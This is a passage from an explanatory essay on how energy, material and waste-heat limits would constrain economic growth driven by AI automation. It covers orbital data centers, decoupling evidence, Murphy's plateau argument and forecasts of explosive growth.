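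Old satellites also pollute the upper atmosphere when they burn up. Van Berkel cites a simulation in which 10,000 tons a year left enough aluminum oxide particles to change temperatures there by 1.5°C. If Musk meets his goal of launching a million tons or more a year, at least a hundred times as much would eventually burn up each year.

### Orbital projects at the end of 2026

On November 25, 2026, the US government authorized SpaceX to launch up to a million data-center satellites (Digital Journal, *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites*, 2026). The network is called Starmind, and its satellites would be 70 to 75 meters across and orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometers (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026). SpaceX must have the first satellite in orbit by November 2033 and the whole network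 by November 2040 (Neenan, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026).

The chipmaker Nvidia has since announced a computing platform for these satellites (Wall 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). Google's Project Suncatcher would fly satellites in groups of 81, all within a kilometer of a central point. In November, Google booked a launch for its satellites on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket (Jewett 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*).

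Launch capacity is far behind these plans. Canales (2026) reports in *Starmind* that Starship has reached orbit only twice and that regulators have approved or cleared about 145 of its launches a year. Even if each of those launches carried 200 tons of satellites, they would add only about 2.9 gigawatts a year at Musk's figure of 10 kilograms per kilowatt, or 0.7 gigawatts at 40 kilograms per kilowatt. Musk's goal of 100 gigawatts a year would take 5,000 launches a year even at the lower weight. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most, though he used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that petitioned regulators in the case.

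If SpaceX launched all one million satellites and each supplied 100 kilowatts, they would provide 100 gigawatts of computing. That is nearly twice what all the world's data centers drew in 2025, but only half a percent of the energy people use.

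## Whether value can grow after energy and material use stops growing

Waste heat would make it hard to use much more than a hundred times today's energy on Earth. After that, the economy could keep growing only if people got more value from each joule and each ton. They could probably do so for some decades, but the amount of growth depends heavily on how readily people accept digital goods in place of physical ones.

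### Quantity, output, willingness to pay and well-being

When drivers switched from paper road maps to phone navigation, printers used a smaller physical quantity of paper and ink. Measured real output, which is total spending adjusted for price changes, may have fallen too, because drivers used to buy the maps and many of the apps are free. But many drivers would pay more for the app than they ever paid for a map, so their willingness to pay rose, though that doesn't show they are happier.

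Physical limits directly constrain only physical quantities, such as energy and material use. Growth forecasts are about measured real output, which can rise or fall without much change in well-being. *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed* (2025) cites research that found the world could meet everyone's basic needs with about a third of the energy that consumers and firms now use. A limit on energy use therefore wouldn't have to keep anyone poor, though that depends on who gets the energy.

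### Has output separated from energy and materials?

Throughput is the flow of energy and materials through the economy in a year. Decoupling is relative if output grows faster than throughput, and absolute if output grows while throughput falls.

*A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use* (Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2020) drew on 835 studies and found that relative decoupling is common and lasting absolute decoupling is rare. One of the studies found that world output grew 22.8-fold between 1900 and 2005 while material use grew 8.4-fold, or about 0.7 percent for each 1 percent of growth in output. If that ratio held, an economy a hundred times larger would use about 23 times as many materials. Output grew faster than material use after the 1970s, but from about 2000 the two grew at a similar pace.

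Murphy calculates that the energy used per dollar of world output has also fallen, by about 1.1 percent a year. Output has grown by roughly 3 percent a year, so total energy use has still grown by about 2 percent a year.

Figures for single countries can look much better than this because of trade. A country that closes its steel mills and imports cars has moved the mining and smelting abroad. Its domestic material consumption includes the weight of the cars, but not the ore and coal used to make them. Its material footprint includes all the materials used to make what people in the country buy, including those used abroad. One study in the review covered 186 countries and found that a 1 percent rise in output was associated with a 0.15 percent rise in domestic material consumption, but a 0.6 percent rise in material footprint. Similarly, France emits about 5 tons of carbon dioxide per person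 at home, but its carbon footprint is 11 tons per person, according to Treiner and Percebois in *Globally, no decoupling is expected between GDP and energy consumption*.

Even after this correction, some countries seem to have reduced their use of materials while growing. *Evaluating decoupling Evidence* (Requena-i-Mora and Brockington, 2026) found this in 25 of 105 countries between 1970 and 2022. Eight of them, including the United Kingdom, Portugal and Cuba, passed two stricter statistical checks. When all the countries were pooled, the pattern disappeared, and richer countries used more materials. In several European countries, the decline in material use followed the housing and financial crash of 2008. Cuba had shortages of fuel and imports.

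They also reconstructed Britain's material footprint back to 1875 and concluded that the recent fall is a temporary fluctuation in a long rise. That conclusion is too strong, because the start of a lasting decline would look the same, and only more years of data can distinguish the two.

The most encouraging figures are for carbon dioxide. The British think tank Energy & Climate Intelligence Unit reports in *10 Years Post-Paris* (2025) that 43 countries, with 46 percent of world output, cut their emissions while their economies grew between 2015 and 2023. The figures include emissions from making the goods these countries import, according to Green's *92% of the global economy is decoupling emissions from growth*.

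In *Is green growth happening?*, Vogel and Hickel (2023) applied a stricter test to 36 high-income countries, requiring output to grow every year from 2013 to 2019 and emissions to show a sustained fall. Eleven countries passed, and their emissions fell by an average of 1.6 percent a year. At the rates they achieved, these countries would take an average of 223 years to cut their emissions by 95 percent.

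That is far too slow for the climate, but carbon emissions are a poor measure of energy and material use. A country that replaces coal with solar panels can cut its emissions without using less electricity. Emissions could fall to zero while energy use kept growing toward the limit set by heat.

Growth on a fixed energy supply looks harder when energy use is measured as useful exergy. Exergy is the most mechanical work that a given amount of energy could do. A kilowatt-hour of electricity has an exergy of 1 kilowatt-hour, but a kilowatt-hour of heat at 80°C has an exergy of only 0.17 kilowatt-hours when the surroundings are at 20°C. Useful exergy is what remains after the losses in engines, furnaces and lamps. Haberl and colleagues found no significant long-term decoupling of economic output from useful exergy. If that is right, people have needed less fuel per dollar of output mainly because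 they wasted less of it, and the savings from cutting waste are limited.

Individual studies vary more, however. In Portugal, useful exergy per unit of output showed no trend between 1856 and 2010. In Britain it has fallen since 1960, and a study of four countries found that it started to fall in the 1970s. None of these economies had to grow on a fixed energy supply, so they were under little pressure to lower the ratio as far as possible.

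### Murphy's argument for an economic plateau

Murphy thinks growth in output has to stop soon after growth in throughput does. The argument began as a dinner conversation with an economics professor, which Murphy wrote up in Do the Math's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* (2012). The later version goes roughly as follows:

1. The use of energy and materials must eventually level off.
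2. If output kept growing, physical goods would become a vanishing part of it. Suppose they make up half of the economy when throughput levels off, and output grows tenfold every century. They would then make up 5 percent after 100 years and 0.5 percent after 200.
3. Food, energy and materials would then be almost free. But everyone needs them and the supply is limited, so "one person could afford to buy them all" and raise the price.
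4. The share of physical goods therefore can't fall below some minimum. Once it reaches that minimum, output stops growing.

Murphy expects this to take well under a century. More efficient machines could delay it only briefly, because electric motors already turn 80 to 90 percent of their electricity into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light.

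Economists mostly don't dispute the opening premise. The professor at the dinner soon agreed that energy use on Earth must level off within centuries. The disagreement is about the other steps.

The second step conflates physical goods' share of output at the original prices with their share of spending. Suppose an economy starts with 50 units of physical goods and 50 of everything else, measured at the original prices, and everything else grows to 950. Physical goods are then 5 percent of the total at those prices. But everything else has become 19 times as plentiful while physical goods have not, so buyers would bid up the price of physical goods. If that price rose 19-fold relative to everything else, people would still spend half their income on physical goods, which would be far from free.

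The claim that one person could buy everything is weak for a different reason. If physical goods took 0.5 percent of spending, buying them all would take 0.5 percent of the world's income, and the price would rise sharply as soon as someone tried. A monopolist who succeeded could charge a lot for them and get rich while everyone else became poorer, but world output would fall only if the monopolist held goods back.

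An essential good can be cheap. Everyone needs salt, but most people spend a negligible part of their income on it. Murphy could answer that salt is cheap because producers can easily make more, whereas the energy supply in this argument is fixed. That is a fair point, but it only shows that the price of energy would rise, not that output would stop growing.

The last step is the most important, and Robin Hanson showed what is wrong with it in a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, *Murphy on Growth Limits*. Hanson wrote the value people get from energy E and everything else N as

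$$U = E^{a} N^{1-a}$$

This is the Cobb-Douglas formula again, so energy always takes a fraction *a* of income. In the 2012 post, Murphy guessed that energy's share might fall from about 10 percent to a floor of 1 percent, after which energy prices would rise as fast as the rest of the economy and cause inflation instead of real growth. But a minimum share of spending does not limit output. With *a* at 1 percent and a fixed energy supply, U grows by 2.97 percent a year if N grows by 3 percent.

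Murphy also argued in 2012 that some people will always refuse virtual substitutes and want to smell real flowers. When the economist suggested that chefs could keep inventing better dishes from the same ingredients, Murphy replied with a story about a friend who dropped a lump of tuna onto a slice of bread and didn't bother to spread it, because "It all goes in the same place." Hanson answers that growth doesn't require everyone to benefit, since the average would grow exponentially if even a fixed fraction of people gained exponentially. This is true of the average, but the people who refuse virtual substitutes might not benefit.

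Murphy's argument doesn't prove that output must level off, but it could still be right if people find digital goods a poor replacement for physical ones.

### A digital sector and a fixed physical one

Suppose people spend half their income on physical goods, such as food, housing and travel, and half on digital ones, such as games, software and advice from AI systems. The supply of physical goods, P, stays fixed. The supply of digital goods, D, grows at a continuous rate of 30 percent a year, so it grows a hundredfold in about 15 years. The formula used earlier for equipment and land can also describe what people want:

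$$U = \left[0.5\,P^{\rho} + 0.5\,D^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho} \qquad \text{with} \quad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

P and D both start at 1. The parameter σ measures how readily people accept digital goods in place of physical ones, such as a video call instead of a flight.

Statisticians measure real output by using prices to add up games and potatoes, so the result depends on which year's prices they use. The table shows how much output has grown after the hundredfold increase in digital goods.

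| σ | Physical goods' share of spending | Output at the first year's prices | Output at the last year's prices | Output with prices updated continuously | Growth rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 50.5 times | 10 times | 30 times | 27% a year |
| 1 | 50% | 50.5 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 15% a year |
| 0.5 | 99% | 50.5 times | 1.01 times | 2.0 times | 0.3% a year |

The economy starts with 50 units each of physical and digital goods and ends with 50 physical units and 5,000 digital ones. Measured at the first year's prices, output grows 50.5-fold regardless of people's preferences. But when σ is 1, the price of a digital good relative to a physical one falls to a hundredth of its starting level. At the final prices, the original digital goods would have been worth almost nothing, and output only about doubles.

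Many statistical agencies avoid this problem by updating the prices every year and multiplying the yearly growth rates together, a method called chaining. With continuous updates, growth in real output is

$$g_Y = s_D\, g_D + s_P\, g_P$$

where each *s* is a share of current spending and each *g* is the growth rate of a quantity. If physical goods stop growing, measured growth is just the digital sector's growth rate multiplied by its share of spending.

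This is why the bottom row looks like Murphy's plateau. The digital sector is still growing by 30 percent a year, but its products are so cheap that people spend only 1 percent of their income on them, and measured growth is 0.3 percent. Output can at most double, however much software the economy produces. In the top row, digital goods come to make up most spending, and growth rises from 15 to 27 percent.

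Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The estimates of σ for firms describe how factories replace energy with machines, not whether people would swap a bigger house for a better game. σ for consumers might be low because people have only 24 hours in a day. Someone with a million films to choose from can't watch many more than someone with a thousand, so beyond some point, added value would have to come from better films rather than more of them. But digital products keep replacing things that once seemed irreplaceable, such as road maps, and a convincing virtual world could replace many more.

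Better products are harder to measure than additional ones. If a phone costs the same as last year's but has a better camera, statisticians have to estimate how much of the improvement to count as extra output. Suppose digital goods take 20 percent of spending and their quality improves by 30 percent a year. This adds 6 percentage points to measured growth if statisticians count the whole improvement and 3 if they count half of it. New products are even harder to measure because they have no price from the previous year, and free ones may not show up in spending at all. If energy and material use had stopped growing, nearly all measured growth could depend on such judgments.

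### How much growth better chips could add

Compute workers are one way to get more value from each joule. Murphy lists counseling and professional services among activities that need few physical resources, but today they take a lot of human time. A compute worker could provide many of these services on roughly 90 watts.

Even digital goods need some energy, so a fixed energy supply would eventually limit them too. Conventional chips could become at most about 80,000 times more efficient, as calculated earlier, and reaching that limit would take about 33 years at the recent pace of improvement. The next table shows how much output would grow in that time if digital goods increased 80,000-fold and physical goods stayed constant.

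| Digital goods' share of spending at the start | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20,000 times | 280 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 850 times | 3.1 times | 1.1 times |

Even the 3.1-fold increase amounts to about 3.5 percent a year, slightly more than the world economy grows now. If σ were 1 and half of spending went to digital goods, growth would be close to 19 percent a year for three decades after energy use leveled off, but better chips would add very little if σ were 0.5.

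The calculation generously assumes that 80,000 times as much computing gives people 80,000 times as many useful digital goods. But it is too strict in another way, because programmers often find methods that need fewer operations for the same result, and compute workers could speed up that search. The example also leaves out that compute workers could find ways to make better physical goods from the same energy and materials.

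Some people may insist on a human therapist or musician. Compute workers can't increase the supply of human time, so human time would become another fixed input, and its price would rise along with the price of physical goods.

### Value per atom

Other writers accept that value per joule can rise, but argue that it can't rise forever. *Limits to growth* (Hanson, 2009), a blog post quoted in Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*, assumes that the world economy keeps doubling about every 15 years, as it was doing at the time. In ten thousand years it would grow by a factor of 10<sup>200</sup>. Our galaxy has only about 10<sup>70</sup> atoms, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10<sup>140</sup> people at today's standard of living.

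Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, reached a similar conclusion assuming slower growth. At 2 percent a year, the economy would be 3 × 10<sup>70</sup> times its present size in 8,200 years. It would then need to produce more than today's world output for every atom in the galaxy.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2009) that value doesn't have to come from more atoms. He imagined a universe that contains one person and one very good virtual reality machine, inside which that person is a god. Perhaps such a life could keep getting better without using more matter.

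In *Limits of Imagination*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered by working out what steady improvement would mean. If virtual worlds got 4 percent better every year, they would be a billion times better after 529 years. Someone who valued them that way would be willing to trade today's design for a one in two billion chance at the future one, even if losing left them with a world only half as good as today's. People don't seem to care that much about better entertainment. Hanson expects strongly diminishing returns to every kind of design, because people find the big improvements early and later ones are smaller and rarer.

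In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky tries to be as generous as possible to the view that growth can continue. He supposes that the best second of someone's life was worth as much as everything the world produces in a year. He then imagines a year in which every second is that good, and a person living such a year for every atom in the galaxy. Growth of 2 percent a year would reach even that total in about 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years, each person's year would have to be about 20 billion times better still. Karnofsky concedes that this is not a proof and that such growth is possible in theory.

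The gambles are better evidence about well-being than about measured output. Karnofsky admits that assuming people are neutral about risk is "iffy". A person whose real income has risen tenfold usually wouldn't bet everything on a one-in-ten chance of another tenfold rise, but the first rise still counts as tenfold growth in the statistics. Real output could therefore keep growing for longer than well-being.

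But the economy couldn't grow forever by producing more digital goods. In the example with σ at 1 and half of spending on digital goods, output grows only as the square root of their quantity. To raise output by a factor of 10<sup>70</sup>, the economy would need 10<sup>140</sup> times as many digital goods, and no computer made from the atoms of one galaxy could plausibly provide them. The rest of the growth would have to come from better designs, where Hanson's point about diminishing returns applies. The case against thousands of years of steady growth is strong, even without an exact figure for the most value an atom could support.

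### Centuries at today's speed, decades at a faster one

These arguments apply to very different amounts of growth, and compute workers would shorten the time it takes to get there.

| Growth in output | At 2% a year | At 30% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold, which takes physical goods from 50% to 5% in Murphy's example | 116 years | 9 years | 3.3 years |
| 23-fold, as between 1900 and 2005 | 158 years | 12 years | 4.5 years |
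| One of today's world economies for each atom in the solar system (10<sup>57</sup>) | 6,600 years | 500 years | 190 years |
| One for each atom in the galaxy (10<sup>70</sup>) | 8,100 years | 610 years | 230 years |

At the faster rates, the bottom row is only hypothetical. Nothing travels faster than light, so in 230 years nobody could reach more than a tiny part of the galaxy.

The argument about atoms rules out annual doubling for more than about two centuries, but it barely constrains growth over the next few decades. The historical record of decoupling covers an expansion that a fast-growing economy could repeat in 12 years or less, and energy and material use could still grow freely during that period. Murphy's question about spending would matter much sooner than the limit on atoms, as soon as energy use levels off.

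Compute workers could also make the diminishing returns that Hanson expects arrive sooner. Hanson imagined designers who had been improving virtual worlds for a million years. If research effort doubled every year, researchers would do as much work in about 20 years as they would in a million years at today's rate. Some of that work would still have to wait for people to try the virtual worlds, since only they can tell which ones are more enjoyable.

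## How long accelerated growth could last

If energy use grew in step with output, an economy that doubled every year would need solar panels on all the world's land after a little more than eight years. An economy growing at 3 percent a year would reach that point in almost two centuries. These estimates consider only physical limits, and other limits could end fast growth sooner.

### Counting doublings

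The number of doublings that fit below a limit is

$$n = \log_2\left(\frac{\text{limit}}{\text{present use}}\right)$$

Multiplying n by the doubling time gives the number of years. A hundredfold rise in energy use, for example, takes 6.6 doublings. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder puts present energy use at 18 trillion watts and the most that panels on all land could supply at 6,000 trillion. That is 333 times as much, or 8.4 doublings. (Starting from the 20 trillion watts used earlier, it is 8.2.)

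| Energy use reaches | Multiple of today's | Doublings | Years at 3% | Years at 30% | Years if it doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output of panels on a tenth of all land | 33 | 5.1 | 119 | 13 | 5.1 |
| The level where heat from fuels or reactors matches a doubling of carbon dioxide | 100 | 6.6 | 156 | 18 | 6.6 |
| The output of panels on all land | 333 | 8.4 | 197 | 22 | 8.4 |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 8,600 | 13 | 307 | 35 | 13 |
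| The whole output of the Sun | 19 trillion | 44 | 1,030 | 117 | 44 |

The last two rows use figures from Nachtrieb and Smith, who point out that even large errors in such ceilings hardly change the dates. An economy that doubles every year would reach a ceiling ten times higher only 3.3 years later. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times today's energy. This looks far too high, since it would take about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet, but using it would delay the date by only about three years.

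The growth rate matters much more. If the economy doubled every two years instead of every year, it would reach the all-land ceiling 8.4 years later.

Exhaustible stocks need a different formula, because what counts is the total used so far. The deuterium in the oceans could supply today's energy use for 25 billion years. If energy use doubled every year, the same deuterium would last about 34 years, and people would burn half of it in the final year. (The heat would have made the Earth uninhabitable long before then.)

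### Getting more output from each joule

Each tenfold gain in output per joule makes room for another 3.3 doublings of output. How much time this buys depends on whether efficiency improves fast enough to keep up with growth. If output grows at a rate g and output per joule at a rate e, both continuously compounded, energy use reaches N times its present level after

$$t = \frac{\ln N}{g - e}$$

Output per joule has improved by about 1.1 percent a year. If that continues, an economy growing 3 percent a year would reach the all-land ceiling in 312 years instead of 197. In an economy that doubles every year, the same improvement would delay the ceiling by seven weeks.

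If instead output doubled every year but energy use doubled only every 18 months, the economy would reach the ceiling in 12.6 years, after output had grown about 6,000-fold. Output per joule would have to rise 18-fold in those years. Steel and aluminum producers can't save much more energy per kilogram, so most of the gain would have to come from lighter products, better chips and a shift toward digital goods.

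### Further doublings in space

Forethought estimates that collecting solar power throughout the solar system could raise energy use to a billion times what the Earth can supply, which is another 30 doublings. Those doublings would take 30 years if energy use kept doubling every year and about 700 years at 3 percent annual growth.

Expansion into space would have to start early. To double energy use once more after panels covered all the land, builders would have to add 6,000 trillion watts in space within a year. The Starship launches that regulators have approved or cleared could carry about 2.9 billion watts of computing a year, about one two-millionth of that. Launch capacity would have to double 21 times to close the gap, or about every five months from now to be ready in 8.4 years. Factories in space could reduce the need for launches by using material already there, but builders would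 first have to set them up.

Once the economy used all of the Sun's energy, further growth would depend on reaching other stars. The region it occupied could expand no faster than the speed of light, c, so at radius X its volume could grow at a yearly rate of at most 3c/X. Yearly doubling therefore becomes impossible beyond a radius of 4.3 light-years, roughly the distance to the nearest star. Growth of 3 percent a year could continue out to about 100 light-years.

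### A gradual slowdown or a sudden stop

These dates assume that growth continues at full speed until it reaches the limit, but several kinds of evidence suggest it would slow earlier. When a fixed input keeps a constant share of income, growth slows gradually while the economy expands enormously, as it did in the economy of 100 workers. Ores get poorer slowly, and developers use the best solar sites first. Binder's power system would need about 5.3 billion tons of copper to cover all the land, roughly as much as geologists think exists in known and undiscovered deposits. Copper would become expensive long before that, so designers would have time to switch to aluminum.

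However, a gradual slowdown can still take only a few years. If solar capacity doubles every year, panels cover an eighth of the land three years before they cover all of it. Even if growth slowed in proportion to the land already covered, it would be only an eighth slower when panels covered an eighth of the land. People might see little sign of a shortage until most of the fast period was over.

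A sudden stop is more likely when an input is hard to replace and the shortage comes as a surprise. After the oil shocks, firms could hardly change their fuel use from one year to the next, and energy could become several times more expensive if its supply fell just 10 percent behind the growth of equipment. If landowners and mining companies see a shortage coming, they raise prices early, which gives everyone time to adjust. The world's land area is known, so that limit shouldn't surprise anyone. Ecological damage is harder to foresee, and no owner can charge for it in advance.

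In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman of Open Philanthropy concluded that any system is inherently unstable if its growth rate rises with its size. It could explode, or it could implode after crossing an environmental threshold. This applies most directly to forecasts of accelerating growth. An economy that doubles at a steady rate is less unstable in this sense, though it can cross the same thresholds.

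Fast growth also makes any stop more damaging to the companies that build machines. Equipment typically wears out at 10 to 20 percent a year, according to *The AI industrial explosion part 1*. At 10 percent, an economy that doubles every year needs about 79 new machines a year for every 100 in use, 69 for growth and 10 as replacements. If growth stops, orders fall to 10, a drop of 87 percent. In an economy growing at 3 percent, they fall from 13 to 10. A ceiling on energy only prevents further growth, but reaching it while the economy is still doubling every year could leave most machine factories idle.

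### Why forecasts of the fast period differ

The next table shows how long it would take to reach the all-land solar ceiling after full automation under some of these forecasts, assuming that energy use grows as fast as output.

| Forecast or threshold | Doubling time | Years to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for explosive growth | 2.6 years | 22 |
| Binder, with solar power and all output reinvested | 1.4 years | 12 |
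| Binder, with people consuming part of the output | 2.2 years | 18 |
| Davidson and Hadshar, with growth speeding up | 1 year at first, then less | about 5 |

Erdil and Besiroglu ask only whether physical limits would stop growth from reaching 30 percent a year. They estimate that land use could grow a hundredfold and energy use a thousandfold, which would allow 7 to 10 doublings, or 18 to 26 years of growth at that rate. Their case depends on quick automation. They note that even a ten-thousandfold rise in output, spread evenly over 80 years, is only 12 percent growth a year. A hundredfold rise over 20 years averages 26 percent, slightly below the 30 percent threshold, so if growth is even, the land limit allows automation to take about 20 years at most. They think automation could take up to 40 years, which is too long for a hundredfold rise to reach the threshold unless most of the growth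 comes near the end. They expect growth to be concentrated there, because automating the last few tasks removes the last bottlenecks.

Davidson and Hadshar, writing for Forethought, expect growth to speed up until the Earth can't support more robots. In their scenario, physical output first rises about tenfold, a one-time gain, as AI directs human workers and more people move into manual jobs. The number of robots then doubles in about a year, and the doubling time halves after every one to five doublings because production gets cheaper with experience. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a similar path, calculating that a robot could earn enough to pay for another in about six months. It suggests that advanced robots might eventually multiply as fast as fruit flies.

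Davidson and Hadshar check whether growth could get that fast before the Earth filled up, starting from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. If 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth powered robots at 100 watts each, there could be 100 trillion of them. That is a billionfold increase, or 30 doublings. Under their middle estimate of learning, the doubling time would fall to a few hours over those 30 doublings.

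The starting number is the weak point, because robots are rare today but power plants, mines and steel mills are not. The energy supply can double only 8.4 more times, not 30. If the doubling time started at one year and halved after every three doublings, it would still fall to three months by the ceiling, and the economy would get there in about five years, instead of 8.4 at a constant one-year doubling time. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that other kinds of capital might improve more slowly than robots.

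Binder's forecast requires no new technology except AI that can do all human work. Binder argues that resource limits and construction delays can't explain why growth would be slow, so economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* says rapid growth would take a few years to get going, because the economy currently makes too little machinery and metal. A person who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder objected that the analysis shows such growth is possible but does very little to show how likely it is. The objection is fair, because the model calculates what factories could build without predicting what people would decide to build.

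Sceptics expect something other than land or energy to limit growth first. Waiting for slow inputs such as grid connections and chip factories could take up much of the first few years. Any tasks that still need people would also hold growth back, though Binder replies that an economy in which humans did only one task in 20 could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. That is 4.3 doublings, about half the number needed to reach the solar ceiling.

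Weak demand is a more serious objection. In his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond argues that people have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what they buy. If owners spent all their income on building more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. One reader of Binder's series asked who would buy a car every other day. Others answered that rival powers could spend without limit on an arms race, or on remaking the world to fit an ideology. The reader replied that these were special scenarios rather than a normal extension of today's economy.

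Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Output would have to double a little over three times to meet that demand, and cheap production would make people want more, such as custom-built mansions. But solar panels on all land could support about 30 times the output that standard requires. Growth could therefore slow for lack of demand well before it reached the physical limit, unless governments or companies wanted the extra output for power or prestige.

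In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent once AI automates the vast majority of tasks, and the economist Matt Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent. They count fast growth as explosive only if it lasts at least ten years. Growth of 30 percent a year would expand the economy 14-fold in that time, which is well within the energy ceilings. Annual doubling would expand it a thousandfold, which solar power on Earth could support only if output per joule tripled. The fastest growth might therefore end too soon to meet their definition.

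### Limits that people choose

Governments could stop growth well below the physical ceilings. Halving the land they allow for solar farms would remove one doubling, which is one year of growth if the economy doubles yearly and 23 years if it grows at 3 percent. A cap on energy use at ten times today's level would leave room for 3.3 doublings. A ban on fossil fuels would instead slow growth without lowering the solar ceiling. Binder calculates that the economy would then double in closer to two years than one.

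Some people already want limits of this kind. An article in Scientific American argues for slowing or stopping the rush to build data centers. According to the article, the world has three to five years to make serious changes before AI's energy demand forces a return to fossil fuels or creates shortages.

Binder doubts that restraint would last, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would be enormously profitable. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move next door. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology. Binder illustrates the competitive pressure with two equally large countries that can each grow by up to 80 percent a year. If one reinvests everything and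 the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much after two years.

The solar figures support this argument. If countries with nine tenths of the world's land banned large solar farms, the rest could still use 33 times as much energy as the whole world does now. If the economy doubled every year, the ban would make it reach the limit on solar energy only 3.3 years sooner. Each country also has an incentive to keep using more energy, because it keeps all the output but shares the warming from its waste heat with everyone else.

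Erdil and Besiroglu also think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, although they don't rule it out. Large data centers are easy to find and regulate, and a visible failure of AI could frighten governments into acting. But better software and cheaper chips would make a ban harder to enforce each year. They cite England, which tried to stop skilled workers and textile machinery from leaving the country. Both were being smuggled out from the 1780s on, and by the 1840s Parliament had given up. They expect AI controls to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it.

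Hammond argues that existing institutions can't support such rapid growth, and that forcing it through would require massive violations of property rights. If he is right, growth would be slow by default in most countries, even without a treaty, which suggests an answer to Binder. Binder could reply that one country with weaker protections would be enough for rapid growth.

The English example may also make enforcement look harder than it would be, because solar farms that cover a tenth of a continent can't be hidden the way a smuggler could hide a blueprint in a trunk. A country that broke an agreement would probably also need foreign minerals and chipmaking machines, and only one company makes the most advanced machines. Other governments could cut off these supplies, but they would have to act quickly, because the country's output could quadruple in two years.
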